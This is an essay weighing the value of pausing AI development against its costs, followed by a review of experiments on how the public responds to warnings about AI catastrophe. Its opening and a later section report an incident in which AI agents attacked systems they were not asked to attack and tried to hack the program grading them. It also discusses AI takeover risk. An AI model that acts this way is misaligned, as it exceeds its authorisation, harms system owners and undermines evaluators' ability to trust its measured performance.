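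Two developments in 2026 convinced Amodei that companies needed the extra time. First, from about the summer, AI began to advance much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

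A pause in 2023 would have stopped Amodei's own company along with the others, so he had reasons besides the scientific one to dislike the idea. Still, the scientific reason seems mostly right. Researchers need a long interval between the first models worth studying and the first models that could do catastrophic damage. Six months spent with the models of early 2023 would have come before that interval and wouldn't obviously have lengthened it.

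Extra months in 2023 could also have helped legislators, regulators and security teams, even if the models of the time had little to teach alignment researchers. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now. Advocates of an early pause also point out that governments can't stop AI at the precise moment when stopping becomes most useful, so someone has to start asking years before. They expect a first pause to make a second one easier by creating the agencies and the precedent. Others fear that society will get only one pause and would waste it by pausing early. Both sides are guessing, because frontier AI development has never been paused.

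Months can also differ in how much delay they produce. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of several measures that Amodei had proposed or adopted. A waiting period stops a company from using a new model to help build later ones until some time has passed.

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous capabilities |
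|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for every model improvement | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
| One six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model | 2 to 3 days |

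These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last figure is a slight underestimate, but their order is still informative. A company that puts off one training run for six weeks can carry on with all its other research, so the delay slows it very little. A waiting period repeatedly keeps the company from using its best research tool. Campaigners who compared only the lengths of the stoppages would choose six weeks over 14 days and gain much less time. Even the shorter waiting period looks valuable by the 2022 formula, because two weeks is enough for 600 researchers to do about 23 years of work between them.

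### When AI systems do the research

Those 23 years assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, discusses what he calls capability restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that safety progress takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough of it at each stage to make the next stage safe. Human alignment researchers are few and slow, so he puts a lot of hope in AI systems that do alignment research themselves. He adds that even if these systems end up doing nearly all of it, how much time they have will still matter.

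In the formula, p then includes work done by AI as well as by people. If AI systems did as much alignment work as 2,400 people, alongside 600 humans, p would be 3,000 and each month of delay would be worth five times what it was with the humans alone. This is a second reason to think that late months are worth more than early ones. But the same systems can also work on capabilities, so a month without restraint brings more danger than it used to. Delay is worth most if companies keep using AI for alignment research but stop it from building its own successors.

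A pause that exempts safety research is harder to enforce than one that turns everything off. An inspector can check whether a data centre is running, but someone would also have to judge which experiments inside it are about safety. Carlsmith accepts this difficulty because he doubts that a total ban would hold for decades, and a shorter one without alignment research would end with the problem unsolved. He also thinks a regime is less likely to be adopted if it has no route to approving safe systems. People who expect alignment research to fail, or to leak ideas that speed up capabilities, would stop that research too.

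People also have to establish that the AI systems are trustworthy before handing the research over to them. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who want the safety community to give up technical research and campaign almost full-time. The formula partly supports him, because m × p is zero if p falls to zero.

### How far the risk might fall

Extra research only matters if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and the formula doesn't say how much less. The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with the problem:

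- Under Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to superintelligence.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety.
- Under Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a limited share of its computing power and does what it can.
- Plan E is close to no dedicated effort.

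Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. If the ten years accounted for the whole difference between Plan D and Plan A, each year would cut the risk by 3.8 percentage points on average.

The reduction in risk surely doesn't all come from the ten years. A world that signs and enforces such an agreement would also spend more on safety, guard its models better and stop sooner at signs of trouble. The risk differs by 30 points between Plans D and E, for example, though neither involves much extra time. The estimates are also only one well-informed researcher's judgement, and Greenblatt has since said that he now expects a smaller reduction. He thought most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies, rather than into campaigning for Plan A.

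People who agree that time is valuable disagree about how much is needed. Amodei speaks of a year or two, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, July 2026), which Lifland and Greenblatt co-wrote, describes how governments might provide those years. In its scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

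A six-month delay can help even if alignment might need ten extra years, because nobody knows how much time it needs. If the extra time needed is equally likely to be anything from nothing to ten years, each additional month has a 1 in 120 chance, or about 0.8%, of being the month that makes the difference. If the range is only two years, the chance is about 4%. Short delays are therefore worth having on either view, although someone who shares Lifland's view should be much less satisfied with them.

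### The benefits that delay postpones

A safe superintelligence might cure most diseases. About 60 million people die every year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive, and Carlsmith uses this figure to work out when delay stops being worthwhile. He favours the case for speed by assuming that safe superintelligence would abolish death entirely. Under that assumption, another year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

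Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival needs a different figure, because deaths during the delay don't end the species. For them, the risk of delay is that another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, happens in the meantime. Carlsmith puts the chance of this at 0.1% a year. To be worthwhile, each year of delay has to cut the AI risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects the first few years to easily exceed that.

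The starting risk matters less than how fast it falls. If a 20% risk falls by a quarter of its remaining value every year, the first year of delay removes 5 percentage points and the eighth removes 0.67, so someone counting only present lives should want to stop after seven years. If a year of delay had to remove only 0.1 points to be worthwhile, they should want to stop after 14 years. But if the risk starts at 1% and falls at the same rate, the first year removes only 0.25 points, and people alive today would do better without any delay. For this reason, Carlsmith criticises advocates who would hold AI back over a risk of 1% or less, or who would demand something like a formal proof of safety before letting it continue.

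Much of the dispute with accelerationists such as Andreessen is over these quantities. Carlsmith discusses a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that considers only people now alive. Bostrom finds that even a very high initial risk typically justifies a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith's main reply is that leaving future people out of a decision about human extinction is a glaring moral omission. He also grants that the other dangers could grow during a delay, particularly if AI short of superintelligence makes it easier to build biological weapons.

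### Catching up and being overtaken

After a pause, companies can make up some of the time lost by using the chips and ideas that accumulated during it, called an "overhang". A pause therefore delays a dangerous model most when it comes shortly before the model would have been built. For example, a company might improve its models by one step a month, stop for six months, and then work at one and a half times its old speed until it is back on its original schedule. A dangerous model that was three steps away when the company stopped would arrive five months late. One ten steps away would be less than three months late, and one eighteen steps away would arrive on time.

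The rush also leaves researchers less time with the newer models. In the ten-step case, the company covers the last ten steps in under seven months instead of ten. Researchers gain six months with the older models but lose more than three with the newer ones, which are more useful to study by Amodei's reasoning. Society also gets less time to adapt to each new model. Pausing late reduces the problem, and limiting the supply of chips during the pause would too. Carlsmith suggests having developers meet safety conditions at every new level of capability, rather than pause once and then race. The stored-up progress would then not all come out at once.

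The other practical worry is that only careful developers will stop. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause, but in the autumn of 2026 he opposed campaigning mainly for companies to stop on their own, a strategy he called SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answered that a company needs a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, and thought the two positions differed less in practice than they seemed to.

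Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and to improving its products, and starts training again if its rivals don't follow. It loses at most the time the trial takes, and it still gets some safety research done. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies don't often act on such evidence.

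How long a trial could last depends on the size of the lead. A commenter in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) roughly estimated the United States' lead over China from the research group Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. A leading Chinese model released on 23 October 2026 had a score that an American model first passed on 23 April, six months earlier. One index and one pair of models don't establish much, but six months is in the middle of the range that Greenblatt assumed for a leading company. Abu Baker infers that American companies could slow down for a month without losing the lead. That seems right, but a six-month lead allows a delay of at most six months, so anyone who thinks that several years are needed has to want an agreement with China.

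Such an agreement could hold if each government feared extinction enough to prefer holding back as long as its rival did too. People often assume it is hopeless because they think each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith compares the governments' choice to the stag hunt in game theory, in which hunters catch a stag together if they trust each other and otherwise go after rabbits alone. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first and a 60% chance if its rival does, so it should race only if the rival is racing. Announcing that the rival is bound to defect therefore makes a race more likely.

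### A pause that never ends

Some people fear that a pause in AI development would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only two things drive AI forward, the slow improvement of computer chips and a huge rise in investment. A pause would break the momentum that investment depends on, frightened investors would stay away, and only the chips would keep improving. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because everyone alive today would then die of ordinary causes. An earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, made a political version of the argument, noting that many countries banned human cloning and the editing of inheritable genes and that it is unclear whether they will ever lift those bans.

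Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear that delaying superintelligence could mean never getting it almost incomprehensible. She compares it to a person on fire who asks you not to put out the flames because they might never get warm again. If superintelligence is as good as its supporters think, people won't forget about it.

Her reply makes a convincing case that a pause wouldn't last forever, but a weaker one that it wouldn't last for decades. An investment slump wouldn't destroy the existing chips or the knowledge of how to train models, and as computing got cheaper, a restart would need less money. Cloning is a poor comparison because hardly anyone stands to make a fortune from it. Governments and large companies that now feel pressure to race would still feel some of it during a pause. But a delay intended to last two years could well last 15, and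 by the present-lives calculation above, that might be too long.

Even on wolajacy's own values, a permanent stop has to be fairly likely to outweigh a large safety gain. If never building superintelligence is exactly as bad as extinction, the options can be compared by their chance of a good outcome. On Greenblatt's original figures, that chance is 55% without an agreement. With one, it is 93% multiplied by the chance that development ever resumes. The agreement is therefore better unless the chance of a permanent stop is above 41%. A weaker pause that cut the risk only from 45% to 40% would be worse than no pause if the chance of a permanent stop were above 8%. The objection is therefore a serious one against long pauses that achieve little.

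### The doomed climber

Everything so far assumes that alignment research makes the world safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that it may do the reverse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, and will only let her fall from higher up, so a kind bystander should refuse. The argument about AI has the same four premises:

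1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that AI can be expected to reach before it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

The three philosophers treat this as a puzzle: reasonable-looking premises lead to a conclusion that almost nobody accepts, so which premise should go? An optimist rejects the first and holds that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The philosophers doubt this, because every safeguard depends on fallible people at some point and because doing damage takes much less precision than preventing it. A second reply is that systems will fail, but people can limit how much harm a failing system does. The third concerns what people learn from the first failure, or the good that AI does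 before it.

That last reply seems the strongest. The argument is about the first failure, and would be alarming if that failure ended the climb. But a company whose AI causes a small disaster will probably fix the fault and train a bigger model. The climber without chalk breaks an ankle, recovers and goes back up the same cliff, still without chalk. Refusing her chalk helps only if the early fall persuades her to stay on the ground. The first premise is also weaker than it looks. A failure may be nearly certain over an unlimited future but still avoidable during the years when people first build superintelligence, which are the years alignment researchers worry about most.

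Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't count against delay. Cappelen and colleagues object to safety measures that let AI become more powerful before it fails, whereas a pause keeps its power low. Someone who accepted all four premises would have reason to want a much longer pause, and to spend the extra months on limiting the damage from failures rather than on postponing them.

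## Experiments on how the public responds to warnings about catastrophe

Campaigners can use public pressure to gain extra months for safety research only if their warnings influence people. Since 2024, researchers have run several experiments in which people receive a warning about AI and then answer questions, mostly about their beliefs. A few studies compare different messages, and hardly any observe what people do afterwards.

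### Headlines about extinction

The largest study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested a common complaint about doomers, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style.

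Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they raised the p-values to account for the number of tests.

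| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
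| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. That is a small change, but participants saw only five headlines. The only sign of distraction is a drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The drop did not reappear in Study 3, which had 4,800 new participants.

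Warnings about extinction therefore probably don't reduce public concern about bias or misinformation. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" However, critics who complain of distraction are often worried about money, news coverage and legislators' time, which can run short even when concern doesn't. The experiments didn't test whether warnings about extinction divert these resources.

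Participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm but about equal in impact. This is odd, because anyone picturing the death of everyone on Earth should have rated its impact far above that of biased software. Participants may have given high scores to everything, or they may have pictured something much milder. Either way, a higher rating in this study is weak evidence that someone has come to expect what doomers expect.

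### Longer texts and vivid stories

People who read more than headlines can change their minds a good deal about AI in general. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, meaning the answers were 147,000 times more probable if the packet had an effect than if it had none. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). But the study was inconclusive about whether the packet changed their views on humans losing control of AI, which is much closer to what doomers warn about.

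The finding about society is the most reliable of the three because participants answered the same question before and after reading. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions the second time, and everyone got them in the same order. People may have found the later questions easier or harder to agree with. The analysis also compares the 97 readers only with their own earlier answers.

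In the rest of the study, another 718 people read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, some of which made the software sound like a person. This wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's substance than to its style. This is a slight reason to expect little from replacing "doomer" with a politer word, although the study tested descriptions of software rather than labels for people.

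How a writer presents the victims seems to matter more. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about identifiable individuals increased it more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This puts warnings about extinction at a disadvantage, since the victims are everybody, though a writer could still follow one family through the catastrophe.

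### An argument about music

Some of the change in a before-and-after study may have nothing to do with the warning. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal 2024 poll that shows how large this problem can be. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. In the main round, 500 people gave their P(doom), read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their P(doom) again. Across the poll, the average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

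After reading the arguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. If the arguments had no effect and the 175 people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as the actual 100 to 75 would still happen about 7% of the time. So the main round is only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

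One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about AI making a large contribution to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising P(doom), roughly as one would hope for a control, but people rated it the third most compelling.

People may have been polite, skimmed the text, or reacted to the introduction alone. The control does show that someone can call a warning compelling without being persuaded by it. One participant rated a different argument four out of five and then lowered their P(doom) from 26% to zero. But the control doesn't show that the real arguments are worthless, because with only about 45 people per argument, chance could have changed the order considerably.

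The same problem affects studies that ask people whether a text changed their minds. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 people one of four short texts about catastrophic risk, and 79% reported that their concern had increased. The four texts did not differ significantly in their effect. Twenty of the participants were friends and family, and no control group read an unrelated text. AI Impacts asked people to estimate P(doom) twice and found that only 20% raised their estimate. Concern is different from P(doom), but much of the gap between the two results probably comes from the method. People who are asked whether a warning they just read increased their concern can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

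### Warnings with a rebuttal attached

In its first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their P(doom), 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split about once in 80 times. The evidence that the 40 people became less worried after seeing both sides is therefore stronger than the evidence that the 500 became more worried after seeing one. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. It did not randomly assign people to see them, so some other difference between the rounds might be responsible.

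This result may be the most relevant so far to the two-camp framing, because articles about doomers and accelerationists usually present both sides. If a short rebuttal reduces worry more than a warning raises it, readers could end up less worried than people who never saw the article. But an article that presents a wide range of views would also contain rebuttals, so the drop in worry may come from balanced coverage in general rather than from the two-camp framing.

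The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising P(doom), which is a problem for campaigners, who constantly cite worried experts. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, and a commenter suggested that many participants adjusted downward because they had started well above that. Researchers could test this by changing the number. If the commenter is right, telling a worried audience that experts put the risk at 5% will reassure them.

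The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments that depict AI as a rival species or a competent agent with bad goals, which are closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise, scored lower. However, each score comes from only a few dozen people.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers that 89 people gave to an anonymous survey before and after the event.

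Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so it could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

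People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One person had heard nothing about it. The four groups started from similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The fall among experts is based on two people and could easily be chance.

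We can learn little about the public from this audience. These people chose to spend an evening at a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 11% in the AI Impacts poll. Even those with little prior knowledge were interested enough to come. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who answered the first survey have no matching answer to the second. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the average change looks larger than it was.

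The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just spent an hour listening to someone argue for a high number, and would have lowered them again by the following week. Organisers of a popular event could partly address this by holding a lottery for seats and surveying winners and losers a month later. Kestin and Soares show only that belief rose modestly among people who were willing to give the argument a long and friendly hearing.

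Estimates went up even though the audience heard objections, including Kestin's suggestion that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. In AI Impacts' first round, estimates went down, possibly because nobody answered the counterarguments in the poll, whereas Soares could reply to his critics. A commenter on the poll had proposed adding a response after each counterargument. The two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains the results, but it would make sense for doomers to prefer a debate to an article that ends with their critics' objections.

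### Choosing the best of four

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

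They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks, then divide by the number of times it appeared. A message with 1,000 "most" picks and 650 "least" picks would score 0.1. The method works well for ranking because it forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary scale they might give every message four out of five.

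Jobs scored highest, and children were also near the top. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, it came fourth out of six.

A MaxDiff ranking can't show whether any of the messages works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero whether all 18 messages would get people to protest or none would. Suppose that 5 in 100 people sign a petition without seeing any message, 9 sign after a message about extinction, and 12 sign after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message, although it nearly doubles the number of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to compare messages but did not check whether anyone then signed or wrote anything. As the music argument suggests, a message that people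 find compelling may not change their minds.

Each theme's score also depends on how well its three short messages were written. One message about an AI therapist who made the user doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Three better messages about extinction might have scored higher than those about inequality. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed particularly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This suggests that people do not reject catastrophe as a subject, though they may prefer one they can picture.

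Two of the study's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and the paper argues for mobilising people around everyday harms. Most of the paper makes that case from other evidence, including a five-country poll and psychological theories about why people avoid thinking about death, before it reaches the message test. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, since a campaign group has good reason to want to know what works, and these authors worry about extinction themselves. But they chose the messages and expected the result they got.

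Their own focus groups give some reason to doubt the recommendation. People cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Any who did write to legislators might also ask for measures that wouldn't delay AI. A legislator may respond to frightened workers by paying for retraining, or to frightened parents by setting a minimum age for chatbots, and neither would slow a frontier developer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such concerns will lead to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm, but they acknowledge that the effort could stall at age limits.

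For the political research behind *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), the polling firm Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 videos in survey experiments and found that economic populism about AI increased support for Democrats more than other topics did. An example script begins by claiming that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises a new job, healthcare and protection from losing one's home, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that the 75% figure has no credible basis and that Blue Rose measured how well a false claim wins votes. Even if the figure were right, the test couldn't separate the effect of the threat from that of the promises. The promises are also all about compensating people for the effects of AI, so a party could win an election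 on them without delaying AI development.

### From lost jobs to lost control

Campaigners can warn about both present harms and extinction in the same speech. The research firm Engagious tested this in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which passages win them over and which lose them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. The sequence starts with current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, then moves to AI systems that are starting to misbehave, then to catastrophes that people might cause with AI or that AI might cause by itself, and finally to specific laws.

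In July, the part of the script about catastrophe cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, on the reasoning that people would believe those who run the companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable and reports that people stopped seeing future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

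This fits the other studies fairly well. An actual event is more vivid than an expert's probability estimate, and the argument from expert opinion had failed in the AI Impacts poll too. The result also needn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, because Trippenbach and colleagues compared one-line messages about extinction with one-line messages about jobs, while Engagious gave listeners several minutes of preparation. The MaxDiff test also took place in October 2025, before the incident, so extinction might rank higher now.

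The evidence is thin, however. The published summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. Between the two rounds, Engagious changed the incident, but it also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Nobody heard the same material in reverse order, so starting with catastrophe might have worked just as well once the script included a real incident.

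Participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe: government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but accepted specific measures, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce them. Campaigners for these policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause a catastrophe. But none of the six is a pause, and most would affect how companies build AI more than when. People who support incident reporting for their children's sake might not support halting development for two years, and belief in the risk of catastrophe probably matters more for winning that support.

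Engagious also played participants a techno-optimistic script, which did badly. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and economic growth, and didn't accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or make an endlessly patient tutor for children. This is a little encouraging for doomers who fear a public contest with accelerationists. However, Engagious wrote both scripts and was looking for a case in favour of safety rules, so a committed accelerationist might have written a better optimistic script.

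### Who gives the warning

The conservatives' indifference to Musk, Altman and Amodei suggests that the speaker matters, but it comes from comparing two scripts that differed in several ways. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a properly randomised test on a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive or a negative text about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, or to read no text. Participants then rated their beliefs on a scale from −100 to 100. The negative text lowered belief that AI would be good for the environment by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. The positive text raised it by about 20 points in both cases. The speaker made a difference to only one of the outcomes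 measured, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

Scientists and journalists are fairly neutral messengers, though, and readers might react more strongly to someone with a known position or a financial interest. In an April 2026 experiment on 635 Chinese adults, Zhang (2026), *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, attributed information about AI risks to a wider range of messengers: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI. The published description of the data includes no results.

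In the environmental experiment, the negative text moved belief by 29 points on average but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. If warnings about catastrophe also change support by only about a sixth as much as belief, the small changes in belief that Hoes and Gilardi measured would hardly affect politics. The gap might be smaller for extinction, which gives people a stronger reason to want regulation than electricity use does.

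### The missing experiment on camps and labels

No published experiment appears to vary the two-camp framing itself or the word "doomer". In existing studies that tested changes of wording and speaker, these made little difference, while an unanswered rebuttal may have made a large one. A reasonable guess is that the label alone is not to blame, and the structure of the story seems more promising to test.

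Researchers could settle much of this by testing four versions of one news article. All four would contain the same facts, warning and reply from a critic. Two versions would present the speakers as opposing sides, and the other two would present them as points on a range that includes people in the middle. Within each pair, one version would call the speakers "doomers" and "accelerationists", and the other would describe them as people who want to slow AI down or speed it up. Assigning readers to the versions at random would separate the effect of presenting two opposing sides from the effect of the labels. A fifth group could read about AI and music, to show how much answers differ when people have read no warning.

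The questions afterwards should follow the steps from a warning to political pressure. Researchers would ask participants for their P(doom), how they rank AI among other issues, and whether they think effort can change the outcome. They would then invite each participant to send their representative a real letter in favour of slowing AI development, and repeat the questions a month later. Offering a choice between a letter about delay and one about jobs would show whether the framing affects what people ask for.

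The same experiment could test the claim in *some reasons to not say doomer* that the label turns a belief into an identity. After the article, half the participants would read new evidence that is good news about alignment, and the other half would read bad news. If the claim is right, people who had read about "doomers" and "accelerationists" should change their estimates less, especially when the news goes against the side they favour.

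These experiments don't require new methods. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages. The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. An 80% chance of detecting a small difference in belief, a tenth of a standard deviation, requires about 1,600 people on each side of a comparison. Comparing how many readers write letters requires more, because few people write them. If 5% of readers write after one version and 6% after another, detecting the difference takes about 8,150 people on each side, or 16,300 altogether. Every reader of the four versions counts towards both comparisons, so the same 16,300 people could test both the camps and the labels. Wilson paid about $1.57 for each participant recruited online to read a short text and answer two questions. At that rate, testing the four versions would cost about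 $26,000. A longer survey with a second round a month later would cost several times as much.

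## Experiments on fear, hopelessness and inevitability outside AI

Until someone runs that experiment, the closest evidence comes from research on other dangers. For about seventy years, psychologists have frightened people about smoking, tetanus, sunbathing and nuclear war to see what they do. Some of this work tests common claims about doomers, such as that too much fear backfires or that hopeless people stop trying.

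### What frightening messages achieve

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger in order to change behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people, to compare groups that received a frightening message with groups that received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (d = 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received it scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

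The effect was 0.43 when the message included a statement that people could take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it didn't. So hope helped, but fear had some effect without it, and Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Raising fear above a middle level didn't seem to help. In 21 samples where researchers compared at least three levels of fear, the highest did no better than the middle one (d = −0.05, 95% CI −0.34 to 0.24). Messages asking for a single action had twice the effect of those asking for a repeated one, which suggests that campaigners should ask for one letter before a weekly meeting.

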